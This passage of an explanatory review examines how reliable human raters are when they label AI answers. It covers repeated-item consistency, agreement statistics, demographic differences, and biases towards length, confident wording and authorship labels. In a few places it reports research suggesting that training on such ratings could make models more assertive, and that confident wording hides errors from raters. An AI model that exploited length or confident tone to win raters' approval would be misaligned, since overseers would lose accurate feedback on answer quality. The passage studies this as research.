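| Genuine but unsettled preference | Expressing a real view that isn't yet firm | 1 (2%) | An answer agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 |

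The term "non-attitude" comes from survey research. In 1964 Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. He concluded that they had no settled opinion and had answered anyway.

The percentages cover only pairs that the researchers selected because the scores conflicted, so they don't measure how often raters contradict themselves on identical content or what share of all ratings are non-attitudes.

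The categories also depend on the researchers' judgement about what type of content each pair involved and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They classified all 18 conflicts over greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but that result follows almost directly from the criteria. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't observe what raters were thinking and that others might classify borderline cases differently.

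Some of the 44 may not involve separate occasions. After the opening turn of a conversation, PRISM participants saw two answers from the same model together, rated both and chose one. If the model produced the same text twice, the rater saw two copies side by side. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that PRISM participants gave an average score of 81.7 to the answers they chose and 54.1 to the rest. Someone choosing between identical answers might rate one higher just to mark the choice. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it can't fully explain the greeting with three different scores, because only two answers from one model appeared at a time.

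The matching also doesn't account for what came earlier in the conversation. One rater scored the same polite reply to a thank-you message 100 and then 50, but may have been scoring it in light of better or worse earlier advice.

### The same request in different words

Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the seven PluriHarms pairs to be the same request in different words. In the 281 observations of these pairs, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time, 16 to 30 points apart 12.5% of the time, and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. Two random slider positions would be more than 30 points apart about half the time.

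The largest difference was the full 100 points. One rater gave the maximum harm score to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same rater gave zero to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

The results for each pair show which of these differences would average out:

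| Topic | Differed by more than 30 points | Average for each wording |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor | 24.2% | 79.6 and 64.7 |
| Finding flaws in software | 22.2% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 and 6.2 |

Many raters changed their score on the software pair, but the increases and decreases roughly cancelled out, so the average barely moved. On the reactor pair, the average fell by about 15 points. Hiring more raters would fix the inconsistency on the software pair but not the drop on the reactor pair.

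A critic could argue that the reactor prompts aren't equivalent, because a request to "maximize reactor power output" might sound more like an engineering question than a request to ignore alarms does. The Goldman Sachs prompts also differ, since one is about which degrees are common among senior executives and the other is about where the chief executive studied. A single researcher judged whether the prompts were equivalent. In a stricter test, independent people would confirm that two wordings mean the same thing before any rater sees them.

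The other four pairs check whether raters score related items consistently. In 31 of 392 observations (7.9%), raters scored the less harmful prompt more than 15 points above the more harmful one. One person gave 100 to a prompt about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. Those scores are hard to explain by any set of values, though the rater may have misread the scale.

The researchers also surveyed 15 people, who rated two pairs of reworded prompts for harm. Two of them (about 13%) gave two wordings of the same request scores at least 15 points apart. This confirms that the problem can occur outside the two datasets, but the sample is too small to show how common it is.

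### Are less consistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues found that in PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the less consistent raters would therefore raise the average rating. If they had erred equally in both directions, removing them would make the average more precise without shifting it.

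This analysis uses no repeated items and defines "consistent" differently. The researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater, they divided the variation in scores within a theme by the variation in random sets of that rater's scores. A rater with a low ratio counts as consistent.

But prompts on one theme can differ in how harmful they are. Suppose one rater scores five prompts about child safety 90, 95, 95, 100 and 100, while another scores them 20, 45, 60, 80 and 100. If their scores vary equally across the whole dataset, the second rater will have the higher ratio and count as less consistent, even though both might give the same scores a week later. The second rater may be distinguishing mild cases from serious ones, while someone who rates nearly everything in a theme as very harmful has little room to vary. The 13-point gap may therefore partly result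 from how consistency is measured.

The researchers then simulated panels of five raters, which judged a prompt harmful if most of the scores were above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but their detailed results suggest a lower figure. Panels drawn only from the more consistent half of raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. The published percentage appears to be the sum of the two. Li and colleagues had also deliberately filled the dataset with borderline prompts, on which a small change in the panel can reverse a verdict.

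Even if the 18.6% were correct, it wouldn't show that the filtered verdicts were better, because there is no reference answer for how harmful a borderline prompt is. Filtering this way produces a stricter panel, which may be right or overcautious. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent raters, or giving their labels less weight, would improve a reward model.

Age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in the ratio, so they could not predict which raters would be less consistent. The theme explained more than four times as much of the variation as the rater did, so someone may be consistent about privacy and much less consistent about self-harm.

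### Inattention and ordinary noise

A simpler explanation is that raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies varied with wording and content, and persisted among people who passed attention checks and rated clear cases consistently. But they give no figures for the attention-check result, and a person can pass an obvious check and still rush through a greeting, so it is hard to know how much inattention the result rules out.

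The remedy for inconsistent answers depends on their cause. A rater who is rushing may do better with more time, but extra time won't give someone a preference between two equally good greetings.

Another objection is that existing statistical tools can handle the noise in the ratings. A developer could extend the Bradley-Terry model with a reliability estimate for each rater and a difficulty estimate for each item. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist but argue that a single measure of noise would treat a rater with no view the same as one whose view depends on the wording. The first rater's label contains no information to recover, while the second's may be informative for one wording and misleading for another. They add that the tilt towards leniency is a poor fit for noise that is equally likely to go either way.

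Their first argument is stronger than their second. A model can include a term for each rater's strictness, which would account for much of a steady 13-point gap. Strictness also matters less when raters compare answers, because someone who scores everything 13 points lower still ranks the answers in the same order. Sensitivity to wording is harder to correct, because the model would need data on how each rater responds to different wordings.

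### Could stress change a rater's labels?

A rater's judgement may also drift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that sustained stress gradually changes which answers raters prefer, and they suggest two sources of that stress. Workers may move between moderating disturbing content and comparing chatbot answers, and carry the strain with them. Comparing answers can also be distressing in itself when the prompts involve abuse, violence or suicide.

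The main prediction is that the longer raters are exposed to such material, the more they will favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. If the prediction is wrong, their preferences should stay stable once researchers account for changes in topic, model and instructions.

Repeated items could test whether distressing work changes a reviewer's answers, but the timing would matter. Two ratings an hour apart might match because the reviewer was equally strained both times. A better test would repeat the same comparisons before and after weeks of distressing work, then use McNemar's test to check whether more choices changed towards the more comforting answer than away from it. A comparison group reviewing neutral material would help separate the effects of stress from those of practice or boredom.

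Nobody has run such a test. The two researchers say they have no direct evidence of the effect in preference raters, and the evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators. Testing the main prediction on existing labels would require records of individual raters' work that companies don't publish.

Their planned pilot study wouldn't settle the question either. It would compare answers from three training stages of one open language model to see whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable. No one would observe raters at work. An AI model, GPT-4o, also supplied preference ratings used in that training, so a change in style between stages couldn't be attributed to stressed human raters.

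### What a consistent rater can still get wrong

A loan reviewer who always rejects applicants with foreign names will make the same decision when shown the same file again, so repeating the file won't reveal the bias. A paired test can reveal it by changing the name.

A rater may also misread the criterion in the same way every time. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. If the developer wants practical answers, a rater who consistently rewards informative ones can still pass all four checks. The researchers recommend looking for such misunderstandings by comparing how different groups of raters respond to the same items, and by interviewing 10 to 20 raters about what they think the criterion means.

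## When reviewers disagree, is one of them wrong?

Repeating an item shows whether a reviewer labels it consistently. Organisations more often compare reviewers with one another, because they usually already have several people's labels for the same item. Two labels can differ because one reviewer made a mistake, but also because the item is unclear or because the reviewers want different things from an AI system.

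### Raw and chance-corrected agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It can look high simply because one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters each judge 100 chatbot answers:

| | Rater B says harmful | Rater B says safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A says harmful** | 5 | 5 |
| **Rater A says safe** | 5 | 85 |

The two reviewers agree on 90 of the 100 answers, so raw agreement is 90%. But each calls only 10% of the answers harmful. If they assigned labels at random at those rates, both would say "harmful" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would say "safe" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they would still agree on 82% of answers.

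Cohen's kappa, a common measure of chance-corrected agreement, compares the raters' improvement over chance with the largest improvement possible:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The value here is low because the raters both flagged only five of the 15 answers that at least one of them flagged as harmful. If they had agreed on 45 harmful answers and 45 safe ones and split on the other ten, raw agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80. Kappas from datasets with very different shares of harmful answers are therefore hard to compare.

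Cohen's kappa is designed for two raters who label every item. Researchers use Krippendorff's alpha when there are more raters, when some labels are missing, or when a disagreement between 4 and 5 on a scale should count less than a disagreement between 1 and 5. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) explains that alpha differs from kappa only by a small-sample correction when the categories are unordered, the number of raters is fixed, and no labels are missing. In the example above, alpha is 0.447 and kappa is 0.444.

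Neither number shows whether the raters are right. Two loan reviewers who both reject every applicant with a foreign name, and agree about everyone else, have a kappa of 1. Agreement can also rise because reviewers defer to the same AI. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of people labelling video with AI suggestions, warns that higher agreement may mean fewer arbitrary differences in where people mark the start of an event, or the loss of real differences in how they see it. For this reason, the study measures disagreement about timing separately from disagreement about labels.

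### Four reasons for a split

If one rater calls a chatbot's reply harmful and another calls it safe, there are at least four possible explanations:

- One of them was careless, perhaps because of tiredness or distraction, and would answer differently tomorrow.
- The reply is ambiguous. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give the example "Oh, that's just perfect", which could be sincere or sarcastic.
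- They read the criterion differently. One takes "harmful" to mean physically dangerous, while the other includes insults.
- They have different values. Both understand the reply and the criterion in the same way, but one cares more about protecting people from insults and the other about open discussion.

Careless errors tend to average out over more ratings, extra context can clarify an ambiguous reply, and clearer instructions can help reviewers interpret a criterion the same way. None of these will remove a difference in values, so the developer has to decide whose values to follow or how to accommodate both.

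### Separating stable differences from noise

One label from each rater isn't enough to tell whether a disagreement is stable or just noise. Suppose rater A gives a reply a harm score of 80 and rater B gives it 50. If they rescore it weeks later as 82 and 48, the gap is stable. If they rescore it as 45 and 85, the original gap was probably noise.

Researchers can estimate how much of the variation in scores is stable by using many raters and repeating some items. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), the correlation was about 0.67 between different people's scores for the same pictures and about 0.79 between one person's first and second scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the pictures were ranked identically.

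Suppose each score combines what everyone sees in the picture, the rater's own settled view of it, and momentary noise. The shared part accounts for roughly 67% of the variation, settled personal views for 12% (0.79 − 0.67), and noise for the other 21%. On this estimate, noise added more to the disagreement than personal views did. The split is approximate because these correlations compare rankings. They also don't capture differences in strictness, since a stricter rater can give lower scores and still rank the pictures in the same order.

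*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) estimates how hateful each comment is together with how strict each annotator is, so a comment doesn't score higher just because strict annotators happened to judge it.

Another approach is to ask raters to check their earlier work. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their labels. Two months later they reviewed everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

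Chew and colleagues analysed these data using two definitions of error. An annotator could depart from the group's consensus, or could later reject their own label. Their estimates imply the following rates for a typical annotator:

| | Clear items | Ambiguous items |
|---|---|---|
| Departed from the consensus | 6% | 35% |
| Later rejected their own label | 8% | 6% |

The annotators often disagreed with the consensus on ambiguous items, but they rarely changed their minds about their own labels. This suggests that many of the disagreements were considered judgments rather than mistakes. The evidence is somewhat circular, because the researchers used patterns in the annotations to decide which items were ambiguous. The rates are also imprecise, because there were only four annotators.

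Standing by a label doesn't make it correct either. In *VariErr NLI*, 153 "neutral" labels were rejected after checking, and in 92 of those cases only the other annotators objected.

Repeating the test also can't show whether reviewers hold different values or read the criterion differently. To investigate, a researcher can interview them, or define the criterion more precisely and see whether the gap closes.

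### When one question measures different things

A question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way for everyone who answers it. Without this invariance, averaging two groups' ratings is like averaging Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures without converting them.

A question can fail because people from two groups tend to answer it differently even when they share the same underlying judgement, which is called differential item functioning. Researchers look for this by matching people on their answers to related questions, then comparing how the matched people answer the question being tested. Suppose younger and older raters agree about how helpful 19 replies are but differ by 20 points on a twentieth, which is full of slang. The slang is a more likely cause of the difference than a general disagreement about helpfulness.

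This comparison needs several related items. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) proposes a method for surveys with only one item, but recommends against using it when a longer scale is available.

*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) reports that hate speech ratings lacked measurement invariance across age groups and personality types. For instance, more conscientious people evaluated violence-related hate speech differently from less conscientious people.

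A similar problem arises when a rater's strictness depends on whom a comment is about. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, found that annotators were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments aimed at their own racial group. A single correction for each rater's strictness would then be too large for some comments and too small for others.

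### Who disagrees with whom?

Early research on rater identity focused on toxic language. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (*Annotators with Attitudes*, 2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 online posts and then answer questions about their beliefs. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate posts with anti-Black content as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation between raters.

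The rater's own race mattered less. Black participants rated the posts slightly more offensive than white participants (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), and the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they rated the posts. In a second study, with 173 people and 571 posts, participants with stronger racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings.

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, 2022) gave the same comments to a pool of African American raters, a pool of LGBTQ raters and a pool of raters in neither group. Their ratings differed significantly on comments related to those identities. All the raters had scored at least 75% on a screening test, so simple confusion about the task is a less likely explanation. But the test deliberately left out ambiguous comments about these identities, so raters may still have interpreted the instructions differently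 for such comments.

Later work applied the question to chatbots and collected far more ratings of each item. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 had all seen the same conversations, so differences between groups of raters couldn't come from one group seeing worse material.

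Trust and safety experts also labelled the conversations, and their verdict differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe on 30% of all the conversations, and the reverse was true on 4%. The experts belonged to the team that defines the rating guidelines, so they may have applied them more accurately than the crowd. The guidelines may also be stricter than most people's own standards.

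How the dataset combines answers could magnify carelessness. Raters answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" was enough to label it unsafe. If a rater wrongly answers "yes" to 2% of questions and the mistakes are independent, they would label about 28% of safe conversations unsafe (1 − 0.98¹⁶). Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from rater error and poor task design.

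*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, a 2023 follow-up by Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, describes a conversation that divided raters. A user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters.

With a split like that, the majority verdict can depend on who is in the pool. In this deliberately mixed pool, 59% of all raters said unsafe. If each group's rate stayed the same in a pool that was 85% White and 15% Black, only 41% would say unsafe.

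The researchers picked that conversation as an illustration, and it isn't typical. Across 1,340 conversations and 252 raters, neither race nor gender alone had a clear effect once the researchers accounted for other traits. Combinations of traits mattered more. The odds of calling a conversation unsafe were roughly half as high for East Asian women as for White men, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem. Age also had a clear effect, although the paper is inconsistent about its direction.

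### Do raters' differences carry over into the model?

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues studied how such differences in ratings carry over into trained models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers on a 5-point scale for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

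About three people rated each answer, and they disagreed 85% of the time. The figure is high partly because the researchers counted any difference, including one between "agree" and "strongly agree". Three people choosing at random would disagree 96% of the time.

Men gave lower toxicity ratings than women. The paper describes this as 18% less toxic, but the figure means that men had 18% lower odds of giving a higher rating (an odds ratio of 0.82). If 30% of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 26% of comparable men would. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities, according to the tables in the paper's extended version (2025).

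Most of the disagreement was within groups. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was 0.38 for both women and men when calculated separately, and it ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 in the political and racial groups. If gender had been the main source of disagreement, raters of the same gender would have agreed closely. Since participants rated each answer only once, the data can't show how much of the remaining disagreement was noise.

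The researchers then fine-tuned seven open models on different groups' ratings, with equal numbers of ratings from the groups being compared. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The AI model GPT-4o-mini scored the results from 0 to 1. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035. Emotional awareness was 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 0.046 higher with White participants' ratings than with Black participants'.

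These small effects show that the choice of raters can change a model's behaviour, but not that one group's ratings produce a better model. GPT-4o-mini applied a single standard of emotional awareness to every answer, and that standard may be closer to the one liberal or White raters use. Its judgements matched those of two human experts about 85% of the time on a sample of 50 answers, but two experts can't represent all the groups in the study.

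In another experiment, Ali and colleagues used everyone's toxicity ratings but handled disagreement in five ways:

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating, chosen at random | 0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. The researchers conclude that disagreement is informative and that developers should preserve it.

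The result for averaging makes that conclusion less certain. An average hides disagreement among raters, yet the models trained on averages did almost as well as those trained on every rating. Both methods use information from all the raters, and averaging would help even if the raters' differences were pure noise.

The weaker methods discard much of that information. With about three raters and five possible ratings, majority votes often end in ties, which the researchers broke at random. Only about 15% of answers had unanimous ratings, so the last method left far less training data. The experiment gives developers a good reason to keep all their ratings, but it doesn't show that the disagreement itself was useful.

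### Should developers preserve disagreement?

The case for preserving disagreement is strongest when groups apply different but coherent standards. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) gives the example of liberals and conservatives, who judge the tone of political content consistently within each group but differently from each other. A majority label would record only the larger group's standard, so a developer who saw only that label would never learn that the smaller group objected.

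Ghafouri and colleagues reply that developers should first show that the responses are stable judgements, because a model personalised to someone with no settled view would learn noise. If two groups differ only because they read "helpful" differently, the developer should fix the question before building a separate model for each group.

A developer can take both arguments into account by having raters judge a small share of the items twice. Disagreements that persist deserve a closer look, and the rest can be averaged out. Homan's team suggests that Black raters' reaction to the lynching conversation reflects generations of racial violence, in which case those raters should give the same answer a month later.

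But developers shouldn't build every stable view into a model. People with strong racist beliefs may rate anti-Black posts as harmless every time. Asking them again won't settle whether a toxicity filter should reflect their view, because that depends on what the filter is for and whom it should protect.

Whether one reviewer is wrong also depends on what they are deciding. A chatbot can adapt its tone to different users, so its developer may have good reason to keep several standards. A lender is supposed to apply one credit policy to everyone, so if two loan analysts consistently disagree about the same file, the lender needs to clarify the policy or correct one of them.

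### What a paired test adds

Agreement statistics compare reviewers with one another, so they can't detect a fault that all the reviewers share. A paired test can detect a shared fault because its designer chooses in advance a particular feature that shouldn't affect the decision.

Suppose two loan reviewers approve the same 60 of 100 applications, which gives a kappa of 1. A tester then swaps the names on the files, and both reviewers reverse the same ten decisions, each time against the applicant with the Black-sounding name. At another bank, a strict reviewer approves 40 of 100 applications, while a lenient colleague approves the same 40 and 30 more. Their kappa is only 0.44, but neither changes any decisions when a tester swaps the names. A manager who looked only at kappa would worry about the second bank, although the test found bias only at the first.

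The test works only if the feature being changed should not affect the rating. In lending, the law prohibits considering race. It is less clear whether race should matter when rating harmful speech. A designer could change the racial group named in a hostile comment and check whether raters apply the same standard to both versions. But a joke about lynching has a different meaning when it is about Black Americans than when it is about a group without that history, so a rater who scores the two versions differently may be responding to the difference in meaning. One safeguard is to ask people from several groups beforehand whether the change should affect the rating, and to use only the pairs for which they agree that it shouldn't.

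## Do length, confident wording and authorship labels sway reviewers?

An answer's length, its confident tone and a label naming its author are obvious cues to test with raters who compare AI answers. Researchers have found that all three can influence people's judgements, even though padding does not make an answer more useful, a confident tone does not make it true, and a label does not change the text. It is harder to say how much of that influence is bias, because changing one feature of a text often changes others.

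### Lawyers comparing legal answers

Some of the most careful evidence on length comes from lawyers. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, to judge AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause or preparing questions for a client interview. They compared two ways of collecting judgements. In rubric scoring, a lawyer adds and deducts points for a single answer, using criteria that legal experts wrote for the task. In a pairwise choice, a lawyer reads two answers and picks the better one.

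To compare the two methods fairly, the researchers needed a ranking that came from neither. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels: excellent, good and intermediate. The instructions for each level set the same grade for all six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. The researchers kept the levels fairly close so that the choices would not be trivial. When another model, GPT-5.4, compared excellent answers with good ones, it preferred the excellent answer 69 times out of 100.

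Each lawyer alternated between the two methods from task to task, and judged one answer from each level every time.

| | Rubric scores | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 1,539 | 1,530 |
| How often the higher-level answer did better | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Correlation with the intended ranking, after pooling lawyers | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

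The rubric scores separated the levels little better than chance, counting ties as half. When lawyers scored answers from different levels on the same criterion, they gave them equal points about three-quarters of the time. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that different rubrics might have separated the levels better.

The correlation of 0.91 looks much more impressive than the 66.9%, although both describe the same choices. Pooling the lawyers' choices averages out their individual errors, but it would not remove a shared preference for long answers.

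A preference for longer answers could explain much of this result, because the higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. Excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. The lawyers can't have picked the longer answer every time, or they would have matched the intended ranking in 99.3% of pairs. But we can't tell from these choices alone whether they were rewarding better analysis or just more text. The same problem affects AI judges. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the higher-level answer 89% of the time, which could reflect either sharper judgement or a stronger preference for length.

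Because of this overlap, rubric scores that barely tracked the quality levels must also have barely tracked length. Rubrics may therefore protect against length bias, or these particular rubrics may have missed real differences in quality.

### Making the weaker answer longer

To separate length from quality, Yang and colleagues invited lawyers back to rejudge pairs they had already seen, with one answer replaced:

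1. The researchers kept the excellent answer exactly as it was.
2. They set a target length for a new version of the weaker answer, so that it would exceed the excellent answer by as much as the old version had fallen short. If the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the target was 2,000.
3. The same model wrote the new version at the same quality level, with an added instruction about length. The researchers repeated this until a version came within 5% of the target and was longer than the excellent answer.
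4. The lawyer who had judged the original pair saw the excellent answer and the new one in random order.

Twelve lawyers made 300 of these judgements.

| Comparison | Judgements | Excellent answer won, original pair | Excellent answer won, lengths reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

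The win rate fell by 26.7 points, and the lawyers now chose the supposedly weaker answer more often than not. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is wide (11.3 to 41.1 points) because few lawyers took part.

The researchers split the original advantage into two parts with a simple model. Let L be the number of percentage points that go with being longer, and Q the number that go with everything else that distinguishes an excellent answer. Length helps the excellent answer in the original pair and hurts it after the reversal:

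50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

Half the difference between the two win rates gives L = 13.3 points (interval 5.7 to 20.5). Their average is 57.0%, which gives Q = 7.0 points (interval 0.7 to 13.2). So if neither answer had been longer, the excellent one would have won about 57% of the time. Length accounts for roughly 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage, but the data are compatible with anything from about 44% to 94%.

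### Why 13 points of length are not 13 points of bias

Yang and colleagues do not call the whole effect of length bias. Good legal work often involves exceptions and unusual cases, which take more words to address. Completeness was also one of the six qualities that defined the levels. A model given 2,000 words instead of 1,000 may cover points that the shorter version left out, so a lawyer who prefers the longer version may be right.

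The equations assume that the reversal changed nothing except which answer was longer. Suppose instead that the extra material improved the weaker answer enough to cost the excellent one 5 points in the second round. The second equation becomes

50 + Q − L − 5 = 43.7

and the solution changes to L = 10.8 and Q = 9.5. The 5 points are only an illustration. To replace them with a measurement, someone would have to check how much useful content the longer versions gained.

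In the original pairs, the lawyers chose the higher-level answer 64.0% of the time when the two answers differed by fewer than about 340 words, and 65.7% of the time when they differed by more than about 960. If the lawyers were giving credit for each additional useful point, a much longer answer should have had a larger advantage. The result looks more like a shortcut than a careful assessment of content. The lawyers may have noticed which answer was longer and paid less attention to how much longer. But very long answers can be tiresome to read, which would offset some of the credit they earned for content.

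Experience may matter as well. Lawyers with four to seven years of practice chose the higher-level answer 74% of the time, while those with at least 20 years did so only 56% of the time. The senior lawyers may have been less swayed by length, or may have had a different idea of good work. Only seven senior lawyers took part, and the researchers did not analyse the length test by experience.

People also prefer long answers outside law. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), an evaluation of AI models that hold spoken conversations, human judges favoured longer responses by 12.9% and AI judges by 17.3%. The human judges showed almost no preference for either position. Some of the longer responses may have deserved to win, as with the lawyers' original choices.

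### Confident wording and hidden errors

A preference for confident wording could do more damage, because it may lead raters to overlook mistakes. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and varied the tone with an instruction that raters did not see. In some cases they told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and in others to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or to use simple or complex language.

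One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the answers, and a second group marked errors. A third rated how assertive and complex the answers were, and these ratings confirmed that the instructions had changed the tone as intended. The instructions might also have changed how many errors the answers contained, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and compared the crowd's error rates with their own.

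The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. The crowdworkers thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers written without any instruction about tone, but the researchers found that they contained fewer, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

The comparison depends on the researchers' own checks, which they admit were not strictly unbiased. Asking the model for caution also raised the share of requests it refused from 3.5% to 24%. The main analysis therefore leaves refusals out, though including them did not change the conclusions much. Answers in simple language also came across as less assertive, so the experiment did not fully separate tone from complexity.

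Raters also gave more assertive answers higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. This is weaker evidence of bias than the missed errors, since good answers may sound more assured. If raters do reward confidence for its own sake, training on their ratings could make models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues offer early evidence of this. Llama 2, which was trained on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality.

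This experiment used models from 2023, and nobody appears to have repeated it directly with current ones. Newer models make fewer and subtler mistakes, so the size of the effect today is unknown.

### What attention checks miss

Hosking and colleagues had a check for careless reading, which could explain missed errors. In a first experiment, with a setup similar to the one on tone, they sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different request. Attentive raters should have scored it below the answer that fitted the request, and raters did so more than 97% of the time. The crowdworkers in the tone experiment were recruited in much the same way, yet they still underestimated the errors in confident answers.

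Attention checks are deliberately easy, so a moderate bias hardly shows on them. Suppose that, in a Bradley-Terry model, confident wording adds one point to a rater's score for an answer, and the right answer to a check leads by four points. Making the wrong answer sound confident cuts that lead to three, which lowers the rater's chance of passing only from 98% to 95%. Between two equally good answers, the same wording raises the confident one's chance of being chosen from 50% to 73%. A rater can therefore pass nearly every check and still be strongly influenced by tone in close cases, where the choice of label is most uncertain.

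Crowdworkers also marked more factual errors in answers that did not fit the request, although the instructions told them to judge facts independently of it. They had noticed the mismatch, which the check was designed to test, but noticing it distorted their judgement of the facts. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression first and then find errors to match it.

Attention checks are still useful for removing people who click at random. To find out whether attentive raters are biased, a tester has to vary the cue on items where it could change the decision.

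### Labelling a text as human or AI

Authorship labels are in one respect simpler to test than length or wording, because a tester can change the label without changing the text. Haverals and Martin (*The Human-Authorship Halo*, 2026) used passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells the same trivial anecdote in 99 styles. They selected 30 of the styles, including science fiction and Cockney, and had GPT-4 rewrite the anecdote in each.

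In a 2025 experiment, 556 people each saw five pairs of passages, one by Queneau in English translation and one by GPT-4, and chose the passage in each pair that better matched the style. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see no authorship labels, correct labels or swapped labels.

| Labels | GPT-4's passage chosen |
|---|---|
| Correct | 47.8% |
| None | 55.3% |
| Swapped, so that GPT-4's passage appeared to be Queneau's | 61.5% |

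The 13.7-point difference between correct and swapped labels comes from the labels alone. The unlabelled group also allows a check that the lawyers' length test lacked. If a human label helps a passage as much as an AI label hurts it, the unlabelled result should be halfway between the other two, at about 54.7%. The actual figure was close to that, so the labels moved choices by about 7 points in each direction.

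It is less clear what the participants were responding to. One label read "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", while the other named Queneau, a celebrated author, and his translator. Some participants may have preferred a famous name to an unknown one, rather than a human to a machine. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but only on AI judges, which had been more sensitive to the labels than people in the first test. They found much the same bias.

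Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable effect of authorship labels on readers' ratings. They published their analysis plan in advance and gave each participant one story of about 200 words, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The story carried the name of a fictitious American writer, the name of an AI system, or no author at all. On a 7-point scale that combined creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend, the average ratings were 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance.

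### Why the two label studies disagree

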